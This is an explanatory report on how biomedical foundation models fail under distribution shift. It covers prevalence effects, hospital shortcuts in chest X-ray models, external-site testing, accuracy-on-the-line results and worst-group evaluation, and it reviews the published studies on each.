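# Distribution shift and robustness failures in biomedical foundation models: what an evaluation has to distinguish

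## What biomedical foundation models are and what robustness means

A biomedical foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad biomedical data and then adapted to many tasks, by its developers or by other groups. The data may be medical images, clinical notes, health records, or protein and DNA sequences. A model trained on tissue slides, for example, can become the basis of a tumour classifier, a survival predictor and a search tool for similar cases. Medical labels are expensive because specialists have to produce them, and the main attraction of a foundation model is that a team can build a tool from far fewer labelled cases than it would need if it started from scratch.

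Robustness means, roughly, that a model's performance holds up when the data change. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined over 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for about 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, offered for 33.3% of the models, was similar performance on several datasets. This is weak evidence because it is generally unknown how the datasets are related, and two of them may share a scanner type or a recruitment rule. Only 9.8% of the models were tested on data from external sites.

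### Pretraining and adaptation

Developers first pretrain the model, usually by self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the data and needs no human labels. One common method hides patches of an image and trains the model to fill them in. Another trains it to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. Models that handle both images and text are often trained to match each image with its caption. Pretraining often produces an encoder, a network that summarises an input as a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called an embedding.

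The next step is adaptation, and *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of over 150 studies, describes the options. For an image encoder, the option that needs the least compute is a linear probe. The team keeps the pretrained model unchanged (a frozen encoder) and trains a linear classifier on its output features. If φ(x) is the embedding of image x, the probe computes the score w·φ(x) + b, and training adjusts only w and b. Fine-tuning also updates the model's own weights, either all of them or a small set. In prompting, a user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model answers with its weights unchanged.

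In pathology, teams freeze encoders to save memory and reduce overfitting. A digitised slide has billions of pixels, so software cuts it into tiles, the encoder embeds each tile, and a small trained module combines the embeddings into one prediction for the slide. Labels usually exist only for whole slides, and there are few of them. But freezing can reduce robustness, because any trace of the stain or the scanner in the embeddings stays there, and the probe may rely on it. Fine-tuning does not reliably fix this. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking among frozen, partly updated and fully updated models; results varied with the task, the amount of data and the evaluation setting.

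### The main kinds of model

UNI is a typical pathology image encoder. Its developers pretrained it on more than 100,000 slides from 20 tissue types and tested it on 34 tasks. RAD-DINO, from Microsoft, is a similar encoder for chest X-rays. Vision-language models are also trained on text. CONCH, a pathology model of this kind, learned from about 1.17 million pairs of images and captions, so a user can search for images with a written description.

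Clinical language models work on text alone. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives Me-LLaMA as an example. It began as Meta's open LLaMA models, which were then pretrained further on medical text. Health-record models take coded events instead of sentences. Med-BERT, for instance, processes a patient's sequence of diagnosis codes much as a language model processes words. Protein and genomic models apply the same idea to molecules. ESM-2 learned to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and the Nucleotide Transformer hidden stretches of DNA.

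### Risk and distribution shift

Let X be the input, Y the true answer, f the model and L a loss function that measures how wrong a prediction is. The model's risk under a distribution P is its expected loss on cases drawn from P:

R(f; P) = E[L(Y, f(X))], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Computing the expected loss exactly would require data from every possible patient, so evaluators average the loss over a test set instead. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) stress in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that this step assumes the test cases come from the population on which the model will be used. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the development data, P, and the distribution in deployment, Q. Under such a shift, a low R(f; P) does not guarantee a low R(f; Q).

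A random split of one dataset gives an in-distribution test, which estimates only R(f; P). An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source, which makes it a better check, but that source may not resemble Q either. Dockès and colleagues point out that separately collected datasets can share a bias. For example, if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, they will be missing from every dataset.

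Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y given X) | Older patients, in whom a given scan still has the same meaning |
| Prevalence | P(Y), how common the disease is | P(X given Y) | A screening clinic in place of a referral centre |
| Concept | P(Y given X), what an input implies | No general guarantee | Two hospitals with different grading rules |

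These categories don't fit clinical practice perfectly, so *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, which the image records imperfectly. Acquisition shift is then a change in P(X given Z), where the same anatomy produces a different image because the scanner, resolution or protocol differs. Population shift is a change in P(Z) itself, because the patients differ in age, sex or ancestry, and it corresponds to subpopulation shift in this report. Castro and colleagues say that their clinical terms match the statistical ones only "roughly", and an example from Dockès and colleagues shows why. Suppose a model estimates tumour volume from the brightness of a CT scan, and brightness depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent. If low-dose patients are rarer in the training data than in the clinic, the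 same brightness implies a different volume in the clinic, so a difference in imaging protocol has produced a concept shift.

Data can also shift over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. Their discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) remained stable, but their calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and observed rates) got worse because both the rate of kidney injury and its relation to the predictors had changed. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* notes that a new prediction tool may itself cause a shift by changing how clinicians work, and therefore the data it later receives.

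*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that real shifts also tend to occur together. When they do, a drop in performance is hard to explain. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that in the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on a set built to reflect clinical variety. Diagnoses absent from training were especially hard, and image artefacts had separate effects. The two accuracy figures alone don't show how much of the loss came from each.

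### How prevalence changes the meaning of a result

Prevalence shift can make a model much less useful even if its accuracy on sick patients and its accuracy on healthy patients both stay the same. For example, suppose 1,000 patients take a test that flags 90% of those with the disease (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (90% specificity).

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
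|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 69% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.78 | 0.26 |

The positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct, falls from 180/260 to 18/116 because there are fewer true cases to find and the larger healthy group produces more false alarms. Accuracy stays at 90% only because sensitivity and specificity are equal in this example. In general, accuracy also changes with prevalence. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, drops sharply even in this example. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) lists accuracy and F1 among the metrics that comparative studies of medical image analysis use most.

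If the disease looks the same in both places and the new prevalence is known, Bayes' rule corrects the predicted probabilities without retraining. A predicted probability of 69% corresponds to odds of 2.25 to 1. Moving from 20% to 2% prevalence multiplies the odds by about 0.082, which gives 0.18 to 1, or about 16%. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) applied such a correction to models that predict antibiotic resistance before culture results arrive. It trained them on three sites, tested them on a fourth and adjusted for the fourth site's resistance rate. Calibration improved most where the rates differed most, and the ranking of patients did not change. But the correction used the resistance rate observed at the fourth site, which no hospital has in advance.

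Recalibration can achieve very little without the right local figure. In the childhood pneumonia study reported in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a correction fitted on validation data reduced the mean calibration error on the test set only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it increased the error in 9 of 26 runs.

Prevalence in surveillance programmes can be lower still. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge in which 11 teams built detectors for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that doctors monitor by endoscopy. The organisers resampled their test images so that normal ones outnumbered cancerous ones by 100 to 1. Several detectors separated the two classes well overall, but most still had low positive predictive values. This is expected at that ratio,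 where only about 8% of the alarms from the 90%/90% test in the table would be correct.

### The pneumonia study and the hospital shortcut

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the development data but not where the model is used. A model that relies on one takes a shortcut. The best-known medical example predates today's foundation models. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana, and trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, to detect pneumonia. Their main metric was the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is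 no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. The gap arose largely because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so identifying an image's source helped predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues found that ranking images by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set.

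A network trained to identify the source hospital did so correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right was a strong clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

A network that can identify the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia, so the researchers tested this in a further experiment. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept overall pneumonia prevalence at 5% while varying the rate at each hospital. When both had a 5% rate, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, which made the hospital a strong predictor of the diagnosis, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to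 0.641.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores have wide margins of error (0.745 to 0.885 for the joint model). The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also used a looser rule than the other sources, counting pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, and this may account for some of the fall.

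The study also shows the prevalence effect in real data. With its threshold set to catch 95% of cases at each site, the network trained only on NIH data had a positive predictive value of 1.5% at the NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai. Its positive results were correct far more often at Mount Sinai even though it was worse there at distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it, with an AUC of 0.695 compared with 0.750 at the NIH.

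### Three choices in every robustness test

The same model can pass or fail a robustness evaluation depending on three choices the evaluator has to make: which shift to test, whether to report average or worst-case performance, and whether to test under development conditions or in use.

Whether a model appears robust can depend on which external hospital it is tested at. Zech and colleagues' network trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there. Its AUC was 0.717 at the NIH, a statistically significant drop, and 0.756 in Indiana, where the drop was not significant. A team with only the Indiana data would have reported that the model transferred, although a drop of that size is hard to detect with the 39 positive cases in that dataset.

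An average-case metric estimates R(f; P) over all test cases. A worst-case metric takes the maximum of R(f; P) over a set of groups, hospitals or permitted distributions. Suppose a model is right for 95% of 900 patients and for 60% of another 100. Its average accuracy is 91.5%, and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. Pooling sites can also produce a higher score than the model gets at any single site. The joint pneumonia network scored 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part, because telling the hospitals apart raised its score on the combined set. Dockès and colleagues recommend scoring each site separately and checking the worst one.

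A model that passes tests at many hospitals may still fail in use. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled with the condition therefore show a tube, and a network could learn to detect tubes instead. Because the treatment is common, such a model might do well on stored images from many new hospitals. But in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, it could miss the cases it is needed for. This difference between the stored images and the patients seen in use is a development-deployment mismatch, a term that also covers differences in users and workflow.

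Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize testing average performance at new sites, worst-case performance, performance against a written specification of required conditions, or performance at the place of use.

### What foundation models change

The pneumonia networks had development data that their makers could list. A foundation model has two sets of development data, one for pretraining and one for adaptation, and the evaluator often controls only the second. A hospital's images may be new to the linear probe even though the encoder beneath it was pretrained on them. Phuntsho and colleagues confirmed independent external validation in 173 of their 705 studies (24.5%), and evidence on calibration or uncertainty in 10. Even in those 173, external validation alone does not show that the test data were also new to the pretrained model.

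Outsiders often cannot check exactly what data a model was pretrained on. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* lists 16 pathology encoders that work on slide tiles. According to its table, the pretraining data are openly available for five, partly available for two and closed for nine, although UNI's can be requested. Developers of models with closed data often name the institution that supplied the slides, but an evaluator cannot tell from the name whether particular patients were included. General-purpose language models can be more opaque. Sha and colleagues list even the size of GPT-4's training data as unreported. *PRIMA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system built partly on Qwen3, a language model whose full pretraining corpus outsiders cannot audit. The researchers could rule out leakage only indirectly, by arguing that their set-up never showed Qwen3 the test images or the original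 patient records.

Audits can narrow the uncertainty somewhat. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared the images in public test sets with 1.85 million figures from medical articles, a corpus they describe as a near-universal ingredient of open biomedical pretraining. For SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, 19.8% of the images had an extremely close match by one measure and 4.2% by a stricter one. The researchers inspected the 20 images flagged by the stricter measure and found that the matching figures showed the same kind of view of different patients, with at most one ambiguous case. The matches show that the sources overlap, but they do not show that any model had memorised the test.

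Xu and colleagues also looked for signs of exposure in the text. A model that has trained on a published file of questions tends to assign them a higher probability in their original order than in a shuffled one. On a public copy of another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five medical and general models showed this pattern, and an older non-medical model did not. Two other detection methods also flagged the older model, which could not plausibly have had the same exposure, so Xu and colleagues rejected them as evidence on their own. An evaluator who calls a dataset "out-of-distribution" for a foundation model is therefore often making an assumption they have limited means to test.

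The other change is that prompting and retrieval "blur the line" between development and use, as Xian and colleagues write. A conventional classifier is finished when training ends, but users can still change how a language model behaves by writing prompts or by connecting it to a retrieval system, which looks up documents and adds them to its input. A hospital might add five local examples to a prompt, or replace the treatment guidelines in the retrieval database. The weights would stay the same, but the answers could differ from those the developer tested, so a new evaluation would have to cover the prompt and the documents as well as the model.

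## The case for testing average performance on data from new sites

The most common way to check whether a biomedical model is robust is to test it on several datasets from new sites. Developers take a steady average score as evidence that the model will also work at the next site. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* is a typical example. The researchers trained a model on chest X-rays and their written reports, then tested it on PadChest, a set of 39,053 X-rays from another country. The AUC was at least 0.900 for 6 of 57 findings and at least 0.700 for 38. The researchers concluded that the method can generalise well to a different data distribution, although the AUC was below 0.700 for 19 findings.

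One advantage of testing on data from new sites is that the data are real, so they contain whatever differences exist between hospitals, including ones nobody would have thought to simulate. This matters because Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that robustness to artificially altered photographs predicted robustness to natural variation weakly at best.

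Second, the test saves time because it uses datasets that already exist, whereas new medical labels can take years to collect. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) estimated that gathering 645 examples for one cancer-survival task takes more than five years.

Third, many teams can run their models on the same test sets and compare results, as in the multi-site benchmarks of 2025 and 2026.

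### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for the practice comes from ordinary image recognition, where researchers asked how well a score on familiar data predicts a score on unfamiliar data. Classical theory offers only a loose answer. If acc_P(f) is model f's accuracy on the development distribution P and acc_Q(f) its accuracy on a shifted distribution Q, then

|acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f)| ≤ d(P, Q),

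where d measures the distance between the distributions. Unless P and Q are close, this allows the second score to be almost anything.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much tighter pattern. They trained models of many kinds on the same data, tested each one on both a familiar and a shifted test set, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. In all they trained more than 3,000 models. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line once the researchers had rescaled both axes:

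Φ⁻¹(acc_Q(f)) ≈ a·Φ⁻¹(acc_P(f)) + b.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is the probit transform. The probit transform turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%. The slope a and offset b depend on the pair of datasets and are the same for every model on the line. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy on familiar data should get about 69% on the shifted data, and a model with 98% should get about 93%.

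The fit was often very close. R² (1 would be a perfect line) was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested on a later re-creation of its test set. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images. The fit was weaker for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, with an R² of 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

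Where such a line holds, the model that does best on familiar data usually also does best on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues add that someone who finds a line for one shift can reasonably expect one for similar shifts. This gives some support for extrapolating from the sites a team has tested to a similar new site.

They also offer a simple mathematical account of why a line might appear. Suppose the two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with noise of size σ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖), which is the separation it achieves between the classes relative to the noise. Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ and move the centres by a distance β in a random direction Δ. The new probit accuracy is

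Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + (β/γσ)·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

When the dimension d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term shrinks roughly as 1/√d. The remaining terms give a line with slope α/γ.

This argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the features the model uses. A shortcut can break that condition, because moving to a new hospital may change the feature the model relies on. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make the correlation negative, and models that score better on familiar data then do worse on shifted data. It also found that spurious features can have the same effect. Both problems are plausible in medicine, where software often extracts labels from radiology reports and makes mistakes. Other researchers have since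 found that pooling different kinds of cases can itself create the linear relationship between the two scores.

### Effective robustness

A model can do well on new data simply because it is a better model overall. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy a model gains beyond what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f)).

Here β(x) is the expected accuracy on shifted data of an ordinary model whose accuracy on familiar data is x (it is unrelated to the distance β above). In the example with a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5, the line predicts that a model scoring 84% on familiar data will score 69% on shifted data. If the model scored 75% instead, its effective robustness would be about 6 percentage points.

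The definition separates a model's accuracy on shifted data from the accuracy it loses in the shift, which developers often confuse. Taori and colleagues compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. A small loss is not useful if a technique achieves it by making the model worse on familiar data, so they also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the technique produces. They argue that a useful technique should improve both measures.

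"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques designed to improve robustness gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points on the re-created ImageNet test, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.23 points.

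Effective robustness is hard to measure for a single medical product, because the evaluator needs many comparable models, all tested on the same two datasets, to fit the line that predicts performance on one dataset from performance on the other. A developer with one model and three external datasets can report how far the model's score fell, but cannot tell whether the fall was unusually small for a model of that quality.

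### WILDS and the hospital task

*WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark that measures how well models perform under distribution shifts that arise in real applications. One task tests models on satellite images from later years than the training images, and another tests them on wildlife photographs from cameras not used in training. Its hospital task, Camelyon17-WILDS, asks whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. The test patches come from a hospital not used in training, and Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to differences in staining and imaging.

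In the original Camelyon17 challenge, teams had to determine the stage of each patient's cancer. The training and test sets both contained slides from all five hospitals, so the challenge did not test performance on new sites. WILDS turned it into a patch-level task and held out a hospital.

The correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data found in ordinary photographs did not hold on this task. Models that scored 95% on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

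One possible explanation is that the test set is effectively smaller than it looks. Only 50 of the challenge's slides have tumour annotations, an average of ten per hospital, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues simulated this by filling a test set of photographs with near-copies of a few images, and accuracy on shifted data became more variable.

Camelyon17-WILDS weakens the argument that accuracy at familiar hospitals predicts accuracy elsewhere, which makes external testing more important. Some of these models were useless at the new hospital. This was not apparent from their scores at familiar hospitals, but it was clear as soon as they were tested on the new hospital's slides.

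### Why broad pretraining should help

Foundation models add another reason to test on data from new sites. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, argues that pretraining on broad data should make adapted models more robust. An encoder that has processed images from many scanners and populations is more likely to have learned features that still work at a new site. The report also notes that pretraining may leave spurious correlations in place and cannot prepare a model for every later change.

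The mathematical account above allows for this benefit, because a model pretrained on data that contain information about the shift is no longer independent of the shift's direction and can end up above the line. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, whether pretraining moved models off the line depended on the task. ImageNet pretraining raised scores on both familiar and shifted satellite images, but the models stayed on the same line. On wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet contains more camera angles than the wildlife training set, which would help with new cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

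*Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (Jeong, Jabbour and colleagues, 2024) summarises a discussion in which several participants took the argument much further and proposed foundation models as a "silver bullet". They suggested that with enough data from around the world, nothing would be out-of-distribution any more. The group objected that new drugs and diseases keep appearing, that a change in clinical guidelines can alter what the same patient data imply, and that foundation models were still uncommon for clinical time series and tables.

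### Two Google studies of medical images

Two earlier studies from Google tested the argument on medical images. In the first, *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) pretrained image networks on collections of 1.3 million, 14 million and 300 million everyday pictures. They fine-tuned the networks for mammography, chest X-rays and skin conditions, then tested them on new data without further training. The mammography models went from UK to US data, the X-ray models from the CheXpert dataset to NIH images, and the skin models from a remote-consultation service to skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

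On familiar data, the largest network, pretrained on the most data, beat a standard one by 1.2 points of AUC for mammograms, 1.2 for X-rays and 5.3 points of accuracy for skin conditions. On the new data, its lead grew to 1.5, 1.9 and 6.3 points. An equally large network pretrained on the smallest collection scored 0.6, 1.3 and 0.9 points lower on the new data, so the extra pretraining data accounted for that much of the gains.

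A model could show larger gains on new data just by moving up the line, without any added effective robustness. In the earlier example, accuracy rises from 84% to 98% on familiar data and from 69% to 93% on shifted data, with no effective robustness. The study gives firmer support for external testing, because the best and worst X-ray models were about 1 point apart on CheXpert but more than 4 points apart on the NIH images.

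The second study, by Azizi and colleagues, introduced REMEDIS, a method that takes networks pretrained on everyday pictures, trains them further on unlabelled medical images by self-supervised learning, and then fine-tunes them on labelled cases. The table compares REMEDIS with a baseline that skipped the middle step. Neither was trained on labels from the new setting.

| Task | Familiar data → new data | Baseline, familiar / new | REMEDIS, familiar / new |
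|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US remote service → Australian cancer clinics | 0.923 / 0.755 | 0.926 / 0.763 |
| Diabetic swelling of the retina | Thailand → Australia | 0.891 / 0.718 | 0.902 / 0.731 |
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert → NIH | 0.816 / 0.785 | 0.833 / 0.798 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Breast cancer → colorectal cancer | 0.916 / 0.791 | 0.954 / 0.876 |
| Colorectal cancer survival | 1984–2007 → 2008–2013, same institution | 0.699 / 0.664 | 0.748 / 0.712 |
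| Mammography | UK → US | 0.869 / 0.711 | 0.870 / 0.725 |

*Scores are AUCs, except for skin conditions, where they show how often the correct condition was among the model's top three.*

REMEDIS scored higher than the baseline on the new data in all six tasks. Its drop from familiar to new data was much smaller than the baseline's for lymph nodes (0.078 compared with 0.125) and slightly smaller for mammography. In the other four tasks, the two models' drops differed by 0.005 or less. REMEDIS was generally the better model, but in most tasks it was about as sensitive to the change of setting as the baseline.

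REMEDIS also needed fewer local labels. When the researchers retrained both models on cases from the new setting, REMEDIS matched the best baseline result with 1.4% to 33.2% of the labels, depending on the task. Retraining could help more than the extra pretraining had. Retraining on all the Australian labels, for example, raised its AUC for retinal swelling from 0.731 to 0.816.

### A study of health records over later years

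An external test can also use later patients from the same hospital. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) studied a model pretrained on the electronic health records of Stanford's hospitals to predict the next day's medical codes from a patient's history. The researchers froze the model and trained simple classifiers on its output to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days and admission to intensive care. They compared these with classifiers that used features built from counts of the codes in each record.

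All the classifiers were trained on admissions from 2009–2012 and tested on patients admitted up to 2021. No patients in the test sets appeared in the pretraining data. On tasks where performance visibly declined, the foundation model's AUC had fallen by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for the count-based classifiers. For intensive care, the AUC losses in 2017–2021 were 3.3% for the foundation model and 8.0% for the count-based classifiers.

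For readmission, by contrast, the foundation model lost more performance than the count-based classifier (7.3% versus 4.4%). Calibration results were mixed, so models that ranked patients better did not reliably produce better probabilities.

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues increased the pretraining set from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients, and the model's ranking of later patients generally improved. They acknowledge that the larger sets also included more recent years, which may explain some of the improvement. Because all the data came from one medical centre, the study supports robustness over time at Stanford but cannot show how the model would perform at another hospital.

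### What agreement among datasets can establish

The main objection is that evaluators usually don't know how their datasets are related, a weakness Xian and colleagues identified. Consistent results across those datasets therefore don't guarantee the same result at the next site. The inequality given earlier bounds the loss of accuracy only if the evaluator knows the distance between the old and new distributions, which nobody can measure for a hospital that hasn't supplied any data. In the REMEDIS study, CheXpert and the NIH images may also have shared a source of error, because software had extracted the labels for both from radiologists' reports by similar methods. A model that reproduced the software's mistakes could score well on both.

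Testing at only a few sites also gives weak evidence about hospitals in general. Suppose a team chose three test hospitals at random, which teams rarely do, and the model passed at all of them. If the model would fail at a share p of all hospitals, the chance of three passes is (1 − p)³. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%, so three passes are compatible with failure at most hospitals. Even ten passes are compatible with failure at about a quarter of hospitals. Testing thousands more patients at the same hospitals would make each site's score more precise but would not change this calculation.

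Public test sets can also become less useful as developers reuse them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if developers aim for the score, they may specialise their models to the test distribution. It describes the robustness of foundation models as something to evaluate and monitor continually rather than measure once.

Defenders of testing average performance at new sites can reply that every other test also samples only some of the conditions a model will meet. A worst-group test covers only the groups that someone recorded, a written specification covers only the problems its writers anticipated, and a local test covers only one hospital's patients during one period. If no test can guarantee performance at the next site, that is a poor reason to reject this one, which requires the fewest resources and uses real data.

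This reply is right about guarantees, but how much evidence a steady average provides depends on how the datasets differ, which developers can often investigate and report. The participants in Jeong and colleagues' discussion could not agree on the best way to make models robust. They were unanimous only that practitioners must understand how their training data compare with the population they intend to serve. Three hospitals with different scanners, labelling methods and disease rates provide a much harder test than three that share them, even if the average score is the same.

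## The case for testing the worst case

An average over test hospitals can hide a failure that occurs at every one of them, even when the hospitals differ a great deal. Supporters of worst-case testing point out that harm falls on particular patients. Someone whose collapsed lung a model misses gains nothing from its accuracy on the next nineteen people, yet an average lets those successes offset the failure. The smaller the group a model fails, the less the failure lowers the score. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, add that serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones. An average may therefore give the least weight to the patients whom a missed diagnosis would harm most.

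Researchers use "worst" in four senses, which call for different data and different formulas.

| The worst... | What varies | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled group | The recorded group g, such as a hospital or an age band | Largest value over g of E[L given group g] |
| Unlabelled subset | Any subset of patients above a chosen size | Largest mean loss of any such subset |
| Answer | Repeated answers to one question, with scores V₁ to V_k | E[min(V₁, ..., V_k)] |
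| Permitted input | Altered versions x′ of an input x, within a permitted set N(x) | E[largest L(Y, f(x′)) over x′ in N(x)] |

An evaluator uses the formulas for groups and subsets to find a population on which the model does badly, and the formulas for answers and inputs to find the bad outcome within each case and then average over cases.

### The worst labelled group

Model A below is the model from the earlier example, which had one group of 900 patients and another of 100. Model B is a second model for the same patients.

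| | Accuracy, group of 900 | Accuracy, group of 100 | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 60% |
| Model B | 90% | 85% | 89.5% | 85% |

Model A performs better on average, but model B performs better on the worst group. B makes 45 more mistakes than A in the large group and 25 fewer in the small one, for 20 more overall. Choosing B could still be reasonable if a mistake in the small group did more than 1.8 times (45/25) as much harm as one in the large group, or if the small group were more common where the hospital planned to use the model. B also has the better average once the small group exceeds one sixth of patients.

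Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) makes the second of these reasons precise. The evaluator chooses a set U of distributions that the model might meet and computes the highest risk in that set:

R_U(f) = max over Q in U of R(f; Q).

If U contains every possible mixture of the two groups, R_U is the worst-group risk, because the risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks and is highest when all the weight is on the worse group. A narrower U can change which model ranks higher. If the small group might grow to at most 15% of patients, A's lowest average accuracy is 89.75% and B's is 89.25%, so A is still better. If it might grow to 20%, B is better, with 89% to A's 88%. DRO in the full sense trains a model to minimize R_U, but an evaluator can compute R_U for a finished model without retraining it.

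### Patients nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets within a labelled class that can affect a model's performance. A "lung cancer" label, for instance, covers both solid and partly solid tumours, whether they are in the centre of the lung or at its edge.

The best-known example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is the chest-drain shortcut, which Zech and colleagues had described as a possibility. A radiologist on the team reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays and saw that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed showed no chest drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the model did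 worst on the cases where a missed diagnosis would matter most. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) later found a similar gap in foundation models.

A spurious correlation is only one possible cause. A second network, which detected hip fractures, had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in a less common location.

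Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subsets:

- **Schema completion.** Experts list the clinically important subtypes in advance and label the test set for them. They found the weak hip-fracture subtypes this way. It takes a lot of specialist time, and it misses any subtype the experts leave out.
- **Error auditing.** A specialist looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did with the drains. This takes less labelling, but a rare subtype may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice a pattern.
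- **Algorithmic search.** Software groups cases by the model's internal features and compares error rates between the groups. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 84% of the low-error group and 17% of the high-error group. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the subtypes clearly.

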